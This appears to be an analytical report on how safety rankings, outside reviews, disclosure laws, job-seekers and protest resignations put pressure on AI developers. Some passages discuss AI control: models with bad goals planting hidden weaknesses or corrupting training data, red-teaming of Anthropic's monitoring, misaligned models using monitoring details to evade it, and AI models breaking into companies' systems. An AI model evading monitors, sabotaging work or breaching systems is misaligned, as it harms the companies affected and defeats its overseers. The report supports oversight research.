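No company did better than D+ on existential safety, which includes its strategy for keeping very advanced AI under control. This index uses more evidence of conduct than the others, including independent safety benchmarks, past incidents and how companies have treated whistleblowers. It also depends more on opinion. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether the seven experts agreed. On one indicator, companies gain marks for answering the institute's own survey, which Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI didn't do. On another, they gain marks for endorsing a 2025 public statement on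 superintelligence, so a company that disagreed with the statement would lose marks however carefully it tested its models.

### Do the scores agree?

Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta appear in all four studies. The table adds three companies that appear in some of them.

| Company | Frameworks (Stelling and colleagues) | Transparency (Wan and colleagues) | White House promises (Wang and colleagues) | Overall safety (Future of Life Institute) |
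|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Middle group | At least 60% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | Middle group, below Anthropic, Google and Amazon | 83%, the top score | C |
| Google | 20% | Middle group | At least 60% | C |
| Meta | 21% | Middle group, below OpenAI | At least 60% | D+ |
| Amazon | 18% | Middle group | At least 60% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | 14 out of 100, joint last | Not a signatory | F |
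| IBM | Not graded | 95 out of 100, the top score | Outside the top six | Not graded |

The studies agree fairly well on which of the largest developers do best and worst. Anthropic does better than OpenAI in three of the four, though by only one point on frameworks, and xAI does poorly wherever it appears. A job-seeker choosing between Anthropic and xAI would therefore reach much the same conclusion from any study that covers both, but the choice between Anthropic and OpenAI is less clear.

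Lower in the rankings, the order depends on what the researchers measured. Google DeepMind is well ahead of Meta in the Future of Life Institute's index but one point behind Meta on frameworks. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta's framework had more explicit commitments, while Google DeepMind's used more discretionary wording. Other indices also count things like safety research, on which a company can score well without promising anything.

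IBM has the best transparency score on record but received no points for protecting model weights. The two results are compatible because IBM lets anyone download its main model and so has less to guard. But customers could form very different impressions of the company depending on which ranking they saw.

Differences in timing also explain some of the disagreement. The evidence on White House promises ends in 2024, while the latest safety grades use evidence from as late as June 2026. Companies' rankings can change quickly. In the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's grades, from winter 2025, xAI ranked fourth and Meta sixth. By July 2026, Meta ranked fourth and xAI seventh.

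The four studies all rely heavily on what companies publish, so they don't independently confirm each other even where they agree. A developer that writes a lot about safety has an advantage in each. The scores are probably useful for identifying companies that make little visible effort, but much less useful for deciding which of two well-documented developers is safer.

### Models at work inside the company

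Developers use their own models to write code, generate training data, evaluate other models and do AI research. Customers don't see this work, but it could affect them later. A model with bad goals, or one that an attacker had tampered with, might put hidden weaknesses into software or corrupt its successor's training data. The public has never used some of these models. Anthropic's August report covers an unreleased system, which it calls Model 2, that was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5, the company's strongest named model at the time.

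*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes four categories of facts for developers to report. The first, capabilities, covers how an internal model relates to public ones, how it scores on tests of AI research skill, and what share of the company's internal computing goes to such models. The second, use, includes which tasks the models do and whether they typically run for seconds, hours or days without human direction. Developers would also report what proportion of changes to their training systems a human expert reviews.

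The third category in the proposal is safeguards. A developer would report whether it has deliberately tried to get a model past its monitors, not just that a monitoring system exists. It would also report how the model does on tests of misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue aims its developer didn't intend. The last category, governance, covers which uses are forbidden, roughly how many employees have access, and what the company will do if a model behaves worryingly.

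The question about testing safeguards has already proved useful. David Rein, who works at METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates advanced AI, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems. He found several new vulnerabilities that a document listing the safeguards would not have revealed.

Developers have some reasonable objections to disclosure. Human attackers or a misaligned model might use details of monitoring to evade it. If one company disclosed that it had moved a large share of its computing to internal research, its rivals might do the same. Charnock and colleagues think that developers can manage most of these risks by publishing summaries, delaying sensitive details, and giving the rest to regulators or to outside reviewers under confidentiality agreements. That would help with oversight, but job-seekers and customers would still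 have to rely on someone else's reading of evidence they can't see.

### What a reviewer saw that the public did not

METR's reviews of Anthropic give some idea of how much withheld evidence can matter. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's argument that catastrophic harm from misaligned models was unlikely. They read the internal version of the August report, which included material missing from the public one.

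Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and much less on the company's safeguards or training methods. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

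A careful reader of the public report could therefore have judged the overall risk correctly while overestimating the quality of the monitoring. That mistake would matter more with each new model. If the models are safe mostly because they aren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, more capable ones will need better monitoring, and an outsider who believed the monitoring was already good would see less reason to press for it.

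The review was itself limited, as it was fairly brief and based entirely on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to remove passages or block publication, but it removed nothing. Jurkovic and colleagues made only minor changes after the company's comments, and these did not alter their conclusions.

Redactions mattered more in a second case, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which looks at how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

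*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the speed-up figures in the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. The public statement was accurate, but someone who read "not yet by a factor of 2" could easily have imagined 1.3 or 1.5.

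METR has also disagreed with Anthropic about how well the company's evidence supports its conclusions. Early in 2026, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the company's report didn't adequately support this claim. By November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from the July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

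Access for outside reviewers is improving. Kanehiro Akinai (2026), writing in a Japanese news outlet, reports that six METR staff have had nearly the same access to Anthropic's tools and systems as the company's own risk team since 15 October, and that Anthropic can't veto the risk analysis they publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses AI agents used inside Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers grant this access voluntarily, so outsiders know most about the companies that agreed to it. METR's reviews have made Anthropic look worse than it would have without them, and developers can avoid this kind of embarrassment by admitting no reviewers.

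### What the law makes public

New AI laws require developers to publish some information about safety, but much of what the laws require goes only to officials. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a safety framework that covers internal use of their models as well as public releases. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report that includes a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, has a similar requirement for frameworks. In the European Union, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice that commits them to sending their frameworks and detailed model reports to the AI Office.

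| Law or code | What the public gets | What only officials get |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The safety framework; a report with each new frontier model | Quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use; reports of critical safety incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | The safety framework | Reports of safety incidents; periodic reports on risk |
| EU Code of Practice | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where publication is needed to assess or reduce severe risks | The full framework and model reports, including how the developer uses the model in its own work; reports of serious incidents |

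SB 53 makes written commitments somewhat more informative, because California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear. The penalty may also give developers a reason to promise less. Anthropic has a "frontier compliance framework" separate from its main safety policy. Mowshowitz reports that when the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that this framework had no binding provisions on internal use, Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

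According to Charnock and colleagues, neither SB 53 nor the EU Code specifies which facts about internal models developers should disclose or make public. A California official may read every quarter about the risks of a system that the developer's customers have never heard of. Starting in 2027, the state will publish anonymized annual summaries of incident reports, so a hospital choosing an AI supplier will be able to read about the serious incidents that developers reported but won't know which developers had them.

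## Job-seekers who weigh safety when choosing an employer

Job-seekers can put pressure on an AI developer by joining a more careful rival. How much this hurts the developer depends on how many good candidates feel the same way and on who takes the job instead.

### What a refusal costs the developer

A compensating wage differential is the extra pay an employer must offer to get people to accept an unattractive feature of a job. Night shifts and dangerous work are the usual examples, but an employer with a reputation for carelessness could also have to pay more.

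Suppose a careless developer needs ten engineers and a careful rival pays $500,000 a year for the same work. Sixteen people are good enough. Eight of them don't mind the carelessness, four would put up with it for an extra $50,000 a year, and four wouldn't join at any realistic salary. At $500,000, the developer can fill only eight posts. It could offer the last two engineers $50,000 more, but the other eight would probably find out and ask for the same, raising the extra cost to $500,000 a year. It could also keep searching, or hire two people who aren't as good. Each option adds to L, the developer's loss of labour.

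If ten of the sixteen didn't mind how the developer behaved, the developer could fill every post at the ordinary salary. The other six would dislike its conduct as much as before, but this wouldn't raise its wage bill. The premium therefore depends on the last person the developer needs to hire, so a survey showing that most AI researchers care about safety isn't enough to determine whether careless developers have to pay more.

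Equitable Growth's *The hidden trade-offs of nonwage job amenities for U.S. workers* gives a simple example of preferences that don't affect pay. If men want coffee in the break room and women want tea, and both cost the employer the same, the difference won't create a pay gap. AI researchers might also sort themselves without affecting pay, with those worried about safety at careful developers and the rest elsewhere.

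One candidate's refusal costs the developer that candidate's value minus the replacement's value. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars for the first year, after subtracting pay.

| | Easy to replace | Hard to replace |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the candidate who refuses | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Value of the replacement over a full year | 2.9 | 1.8 |
| Delay before the replacement starts | None | Six months |
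| Value of the replacement in the first year | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Cost of the refusal in the first year | 0.1 | 2.1 |

The two candidates are equally good, but the developer loses 21 times as much if one refuses as it does if the other refuses. The loss per refusal will also tend to rise as more people refuse, because the developer has to go further down its list of candidates.

People who can improve the most capable models are probably hard to replace. *Researchers United?*, a venture capitalist's early 2025 article for Brookings, reports that an accomplished AI technologist once said perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The number had since grown, but the work often requires a doctorate, which takes years to earn. Standout researchers were receiving $5 million or more a year.

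Ordinary software engineers have much less leverage. SignalFire (2026), a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online data, found that twelve large technology companies were hiring about 65% fewer new graduates than in 2019. There were also more experienced candidates per opening than at any time in the past decade. If one engineer turns down an AI developer, the company can probably find another quickly. Even the scarce researchers may lose their advantage, since AI is automating more of their work.

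### What workers give up for a responsible employer

Economists have tested whether responsible employers can hire more cheaply, though not at AI developers. For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a company and recruited real workers. Advertising the company's social responsibility increased the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% rise in wages would have. It also attracted people who were more productive and did better work.

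Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, studied how much pay people asked for. In one experiment, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for very small jobs, applied to spend a minute interpreting images for up to 30 cents. Most of them, chosen at random, first read about the employer's donations to charity. All then marked which payments they would accept. The experimenter drew a payment at random and gave the job only to those who had agreed to that amount, so nobody could gain by overstating the pay they required.

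Among the 434 workers in the final sample, those who hadn't read about the donations wanted at least 15.8 cents on average, and those who had read about them wanted at least 14.0 cents. The difference of about 11% was only marginally significant. The effect was much stronger among workers with perfect approval ratings from past employers. These workers asked for about 7 cents more than others when they hadn't read about the donations, but gave up most of that premium when they had.

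Burbano's other experiment involved a real start-up that was hiring for data entry on Elance, a site for larger freelance jobs. Some applicants read that the company wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment. Their bids averaged $73, 44% less than the other applicants' average of $131. But only 79 people bid, and a few very high bids exaggerated the difference. Excluding the top and bottom 2% of bids and adjusting for differences between the applicants reduced the gap to about $33. The message also promised excellent service to customers, and Burbano couldn't separate the effect of that promise from the effect of the rest of the message.

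The workers in these experiments may have been acting in their own interest. In the Mechanical Turk experiment, those who took the donations as a sign that the employer would treat them fairly asked for less pay than those who didn't. An engineer might likewise see a developer's careful testing as a sign that it keeps its promises to staff. Developers would then face pressure even from candidates who don't care about strangers. But a developer known for treating its employees well could escape that pressure while treating everyone else badly.

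Small online jobs are weak evidence about careers, so wage records are a useful complement. Krueger, Metzger and Wu (2026), in *The Sustainability Wage Gap*, used records of Sweden's entire private-sector workforce from 2001 to 2017. They asked 300 people online to rate how environmentally sustainable 95 sectors were, and counted the top fifth as sustainable. Their main analysis covered men, because military enlistment tests had measured men's skills. Workers in the sustainable sectors earned about 8% less than similar workers in the same occupation in other sectors.

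The gap was about 5% among people who had worked in both kinds of sector. Within industries, workers at the companies with the highest environmental ratings earned about 4% less than their peers. Krueger and colleagues also found that companies paid higher wages in years when the press reported on their environmental, social or governance problems. This result is the closest to what an AI developer might face after a safety scandal. The study isn't an experiment, so some unmeasured advantage of sustainable employers could explain part of the gap. The researchers found no sign that shorter hours or faster promotion did.

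A company may not keep all these savings. List and Momeni (2021) hired more than 3,000 workers for *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* and found that introducing social responsibility led 20% more of them to shirk their main duty. They suggest that working for a virtuous company made people feel entitled to behave a little worse.

If AI researchers are like Swedish employees, a careless developer might have to pay them around 5% more. For a researcher on $5 million, that would be $250,000, which is small for the industry. OpenAI reportedly offered some researchers bonuses of more than $2 million, plus $20 million or more in extra shares, to stop them joining a start-up (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). A developer that can do this can easily pay enough to overcome a mild preference for safety. The premium would matter more across a whole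 workforce. If a developer had 3,000 employees earning an average of $600,000, an extra 5% would cost it $90 million a year, enough to pay for a lot of testing.

### Asking for safety before accepting

Turning down a job without explanation, like other kinds of exit, doesn't tell the developer what was wrong. In 2023, an anonymous employee of an AI developer published advice on getting round this, arguing that a company cares far more about someone's opinion after offering them a job than when they were only posting criticism online.

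The advice is for candidates who receive an offer to thank the recruiter and explain that a few changes would make the decision easy. They might ask for a properly staffed alignment team (the people who try to make models pursue the aims their developers intend), a credible public safety plan or better information security. Candidates who decline should email the recruiter the specific reason, and say so if they took a job at a more safety-conscious employer instead. Those who accept should publicly praise any safety practices that helped persuade them, so that other employers see what recruits want.

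Job-seekers who weigh safety could influence AI developers because recruiters have to account for the people they fail to hire. One candidate's complaint about a missing whistleblower policy may go no further than the recruiter, but if ten candidates make the same complaint, someone senior has to deal with it as a recruitment problem.

There is little evidence that it does work. The employee had seen offer-holders win concessions and had heard recruiters say that such requests influenced their company's strategy, but named no company and described no concession. It is also unclear whether the developers would have made the same changes anyway. Some concessions are harder to enforce than others. If a developer breaks a promise to expand its safety team, the new recruit has already signed the contract and lost their leverage. A written right to criticise the company after leaving is narrower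 but much easier to enforce.

### Where AI researchers have gone

People have often cited engineers' moves to Anthropic as evidence that safety attracts talent. The best-known figures come from SignalFire (2025), which analysed public LinkedIn profiles. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way, and between DeepMind and Anthropic the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. Of employees hired at least two years earlier, 80% at Anthropic had stayed for two years, compared with 78% at DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI.

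Ratios like these can mislead when companies differ in size. Suppose one company has 5,000 engineers and another has 500, and 1% of each group moves to the other. Fifty people would go one way and five the other. If SignalFire's ratios are simple counts of moves, they could look lopsided even if engineers had no preference between the two companies. SignalFire expected some of the movement, because Anthropic was a fashionable new start-up and DeepMind had a larger, longer-serving staff.

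Anthropic and DeepMind have nearly the same retention figures, and staying isn't always a free choice. Nolan reported that DeepMind was barring some researchers from joining competitors for six to twelve months after they left. SignalFire credited Anthropic's success to its culture, the autonomy it gives researchers and the popularity of its Claude models with programmers, and didn't mention safety. Nolan thought that Anthropic's commitment to safety had also attracted some top engineers, citing Jan Leike, who criticised OpenAI's priorities when he left it for Anthropic in 2024.

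SignalFire didn't update these comparisons in its 2026 report, but another company, Zeki Data, has more recent figures. It tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering at ten companies, and *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports the results. In 2025, Anthropic hired 22 people in these roles for each one who left, while OpenAI hired 5.7 and Meta hired 3. DeepMind's ratio of hires to departures fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

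A fast-growing company will have a high ratio even if its staff are no happier than staff elsewhere. The last column below shows what the ratio would be if every company lost 10% of its staff each year and grew at the rate Zeki reports.

| Company | Actual hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff since 2022 | Hires per departure if 10% left each year |
|---|---|---|---|
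| Anthropic | 22 | 152% | 16.2 |
| OpenAI | 5.7 | 97% | 10.7 |
| Google DeepMind | About 2 | 27% | 3.7 |

Growth alone would put the three companies in the same order. Anthropic does somewhat better than its growth would predict and the other two do worse, which may mean that Anthropic's staff are less inclined to leave. The comparison is loose, since the growth rates are averages over several years. It is also slightly unfair to Anthropic, because a company can't grow that fast unless people want to join.

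Of the people who left DeepMind over twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic its highest safety grade and placed Meta well below Google DeepMind. If safety had been the leavers' main motive, Meta should not have attracted nearly as many of them as Anthropic did.

Current and former DeepMind staff gave Nolan other explanations: large cash offers, low morale, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. DeepMind had also made it harder to publish research, and some staff who had joined to do open-ended science resented having to build products. This suggests that researchers with scarce skills will leave over something other than pay, though here the concern was their freedom to choose and publish their research rather than public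 safety.

Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* adds access to computing power, influence over what the company builds, and ideological differences to the list of motives. A source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was worried that recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission. If he is right, Anthropic's improving hiring figures are becoming weaker evidence that job-seekers prefer safety.

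Events in 2025 suggest the opposite. When Meta was offering enormous salaries to rivals' researchers, Amodei refused to match them. He said employees were staying anyway, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic's quiet edge in the AI talent war*. Some presumably stayed out of conviction, but anyone who left would have given up future awards of Anthropic shares, so turning down a higher salary wasn't necessarily a financial sacrifice.

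Neither SignalFire nor Zeki recorded why people moved, or how many candidates turned down an offer because of a developer's conduct. To isolate the effect of safety, researchers would need to compare people who had similar offers from two developers, or check whether a developer's jobs became harder to fill after a serious incident. Until someone does, staff moves are at best weak evidence of how much safety matters to employees.

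### Who takes the job instead

Refusals may also change who works at a careless developer. If 40% of qualified candidates are worried about AI risk and half of the worried ones refuse to join, 60 unworried and 20 worried people remain out of every 100 candidates. If the developer hires from them at random, only 25% of its recruits will be worried, instead of 40%. The developer pays more for labour because fewer people are willing to join, but it also hears fewer objections from its staff.

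Some developers might consider this a benefit. The Brookings article mentions an urge at some AI companies to hire only "true believers", who will be less critical. Higher pay could strengthen the effect by attracting people who care mainly about money. The result resembles Hirschman's problem with the public schools, except that the people most likely to complain never join, rather than leaving.

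In a 2023 review, 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers with a large social impact, weighed the arguments for and against joining AI developers. Its overall recommendation was "it's complicated". It argued in favour that many jobs at these companies mainly reduce risk, including safety research and work to protect models from theft. Employees can also become part of a company's conscience, it added, and can complain, inform outsiders or resign if they see something seriously harmful. The review expected only modest effects from this, since few people below senior level influence specific decisions. It also advised employees to spend nearly all their time doing their own job well, because criticism carries more weight from a high performer.

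The main argument against joining is that the employee's work may speed up AI development and leave society less time to prepare. Some experts warned 80,000 Hours that employees can come to think safety is less important simply because their colleagues do. If that happens often, recruits who are worried about safety may lose that concern before they gain any influence. The 80,000 Hours review suggested spending time with people outside the company who share one's concerns, and saving enough money to be able to leave.

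One reader compared the question to whether people should work for an oil company. The reader argued that people worried about AI had already given the developers respectability they didn't deserve, and that outside pressure would achieve more. A member of 80,000 Hours replied that a careful AI project, unlike an oil company, might greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether a careful developer at the forefront makes the world safer, and data about hiring can't settle that.

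People who agree that candidates should be selective may still disagree about which developers to avoid. 80,000 Hours declined to say whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic was the best choice, because the people it consulted had strong, conflicting opinions. If half of the worried candidates avoid one developer and half avoid its rival, neither company has much reason to change.

The experiments partly answer the selection objection. In Burbano's first experiment, the best workers responded most to the employer's good deeds, and Hedblom and colleagues found that a responsible image attracted more productive people. If the same is true of AI researchers, a careless developer that loses candidates worried about safety will also lose some of its most capable candidates, and it will notice that loss more than the absence of complaints.

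The strength of the objection depends on the job. When a brilliant researcher refuses to make a careless developer's models more powerful, the company loses scarce labour, and the post would probably have given its holder little say over safety anyway. If a safety tester refuses, the company may be able to fill the post within weeks, and the replacement may be quicker to approve a doubtful model. A worried candidate therefore has a stronger case for turning down the first job than the second. 80,000 Hours similarly advised people not to work on making the training of very large models more efficient unless they were confident that the developer was a force for good, and it was much more positive about jobs in safety and security.

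## Staff who resign over safety

An employee who resigns in protest deprives an AI developer of a worker, as does a candidate who declines an offer, but the employee may also have something to tell outsiders. Unlike the candidate, who knew the developer mainly by reputation, the employee has seen test results and sat in meetings about when to release a model, and may have given up a lot of money to be able to talk about what they saw.

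These two effects can differ greatly in size. As with job-seekers, a researcher who makes models more capable is probably harder to replace than someone who writes safety reports. The people who know most about a developer's safety may therefore be the easiest for it to replace. Their resignations put pressure on the developer mainly when other people hear about them and react.

### What outsiders can infer

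Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30% chance that a developer's safety practices are poor. In any given year, a developer with poor practices has a 60% chance of a public resignation over safety. One with adequate practices has a 30% chance, because people sometimes quit over a difference of opinion or a misunderstanding. (All these numbers are invented.) Then somebody resigns. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

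chance of poor practice = (0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 0.18 / 0.39 ≈ 46%

In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, 30 have poor practices and 70 have adequate ones. Public resignations have occurred at 18 of the 30 and 21 of the 70, so 18 of the 39 developers with a resignation, or 46%, have poor practices. An investor who learns of a resignation should therefore worry more than before, because the chance of poor practices has risen from 30% to 46%, but should still consider adequate practices slightly more likely.

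The result depends on how much more likely a resignation is at a poor developer than at an adequate one, which here is twice as likely. The ratio is probably higher when the employee gives something up to resign, since few people would sacrifice a fortune to complain about a company they thought was fairly careful. If such a resignation has a 20% chance at a poor developer and a 4% chance at an adequate one, it raises the investor's estimate of the probability that the developer is poor from 30% to 68%.

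The strength of a resignation as evidence also depends on the developer's size. If each employee of a developer with adequate safety practices has a 1 in 10,000 chance of resigning publicly over safety in a year, the chance of at least one such resignation is about 5% with 500 employees and about 39% with 5,000. At a very large developer, somebody will probably resign in protest whatever its practices are, so a single resignation is weak evidence that those practices are inadequate.

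Agreements that forbid departing staff from criticising the company weaken the inference further. The table shows what happens if they prevent half of public resignations.

| Who uses silence agreements | Chance of a public resignation if practice is poor | Chance if practice is adequate | Estimate of poor practice after a resignation | Estimate if nobody resigns publicly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.6 | 0.3 | 46% | 20% |
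| Every developer | 0.3 | 0.15 | 46% | 26% |
| Only developers with poor practices | 0.3 | 0.3 | 30% | 30% |

If every developer uses the agreements, a resignation is as informative as before, but the lack of one is less reassuring. If only developers with poor safety use them, the investor learns nothing from a resignation or the lack of one. This is plausible because a developer with more to hide has more reason to pay for silence. An investor who doesn't know about the agreements will use the first row and feel safer than the evidence warrants.

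### OpenAI's departures from 2020 to 2024

Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic with several colleagues in 2021. OpenAI said the group's new project would probably focus less on products and more on research. Amodei later denied they had left because of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2024 that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to pursue your own with people you trust.

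Anthropic's founders accused OpenAI of very little at the time, so outsiders had little to learn from their exit. The loss of labour was much more serious, since the group included people who had built GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model. OpenAI also gained a rival that has long presented itself as the more responsible company, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) notes. The new company gave researchers who worried about safety another place to work, and it also added a competitor to the AI race.

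The 2024 departures were more public. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both resigned in May. The team studied how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had a lot more to do. Later that month OpenAI's board set up a safety and security committee, but the company also disbanded the Superalignment team, which Lawfare called very bad news.

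Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* cites reporting that the team never got the computing power OpenAI had promised it. This claim is more useful to an outsider than a general complaint about culture because it concerns a specific promise, and an auditor with access to the company's records could check it.

Other former employees described a similar decline. William Saunders, who had been on the same team, compared OpenAI to the *Titanic*, according to Tangermann's *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*. Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI was fairly close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) but wasn't ready for the consequences. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Kokotajlo also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research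 about the risks. OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment.

Miles Brundage, OpenAI's senior adviser on AGI readiness, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company. Obsolete's *End of an Era* reports that he thought OpenAI wasn't ready for AGI, and that OpenAI also disbanded his team. Fortune (2025) reports that Steven Adler, another safety researcher, later said AI companies were taking a very risky gamble.

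An investor would overcount by treating each of these people as a separate witness, because several had worked together and lived through the same events, including Altman's brief removal as chief executive in 2023. But they held different jobs and mostly made the same complaint, that OpenAI was putting products ahead of preparation, so it is hard to explain the complaint as one person's grievance.

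### The 2026 resignations

Two safety researchers left within days of each other in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's safeguards research team, posted a letter warning that "the world is in peril". He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he didn't specify why he was leaving, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI with an essay in the *New York Times*. She objected to the company's advertising strategy and feared that ChatGPT could manipulate its users.

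Customers could act more easily on Hitzig's complaint than on Sharma's, because someone who dislikes advertisements in a chatbot can look for a product without them, while Sharma's letter doesn't make clear which practice Anthropic ought to change. Some coverage treated the resignations of two xAI co-founders in the same week as part of the same trend, although founders can leave for many reasons. Tech Brew (2026) drew attention to the timing of another OpenAI employee's departure. She had opposed a planned adult mode for ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation, but the timing alone doesn't establish why she left. It is hard to identify any policy change that resulted from the February departures.

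Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 8 September got far more attention. Coxon had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" by racing towards AI that can improve itself. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff hadn't fully grasped what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but were trying to build such AI first because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

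More than 100 million people saw the posts. Neither company immediately answered requests for comment, but two senior Anthropic researchers supported parts of what Coxon had said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more concerned.

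Coxon gave up money by leaving Anthropic. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had resigned two months before any of his shares would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, a competitor, but he had criticised OpenAI at least as harshly as he had Anthropic.

He also said that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he worried that pressure to race would lead it to skip steps in the future. His resignation is therefore weaker evidence of poor practice at Anthropic than the headlines suggested, and better evidence that people inside these companies think the whole industry is on a dangerous path. This is important if true, but it gives a customer little reason to prefer one developer to another, and market pressure on a developer depends on people having a better alternative.

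David Robinson left OpenAI in late September 2026 after three and a half years, during which he led the drafting of its current safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He explained why he left in *The Atlantic* on 3 October. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI companies weren't being "nearly careful enough".

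Robinson's argument was mostly about culture. OpenAI releases a product, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, a method it calls iterative deployment. He thought this guaranteed occasional failures, which would get bigger as models became more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or airports, where one person's mistake shouldn't be enough to cause a disaster. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe.

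According to *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻's account of his essay, OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm about a model in training, but the system didn't shut the model down, and staff stopped the run by hand two and a half hours later. One way to judge whether OpenAI has improved is to ask how long it would take to stop such a run now.

OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. It had paused training of its most advanced models before the essay appeared, so the essay can't have caused the pause.

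Matias (2026), a researcher who knows Robinson, called him principled and pragmatic and saw his giving up on reform from inside as a reason for others to act. A resignation by someone who would normally stay and try to fix problems is stronger evidence than one by someone who is quick to quit, but strangers can't easily tell which kind of person has resigned. Some commentators were much less impressed. 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) describes online demands that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. That would help readers judge how much money the person gave up by resigning.

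### Did Coxon's post lead to the calls for a slowdown?

On 12 September, four days after Coxon's post, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman supported a voluntary slowdown. The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026) mentions Coxon's departure immediately after describing Amodei's call, but it gives only the order of events and doesn't report that the departure led to the call.

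Concern had already been growing for several other reasons. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into real companies' systems, and both developers had paused some of their work while they investigated. In July, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a letter asking for ways to slow automated AI development. Nolan reports that the pauses were partly a response to this concern. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, spoke out on 6 September, two days before Coxon (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion*). By June, Amodei had complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far too slowly for AI.

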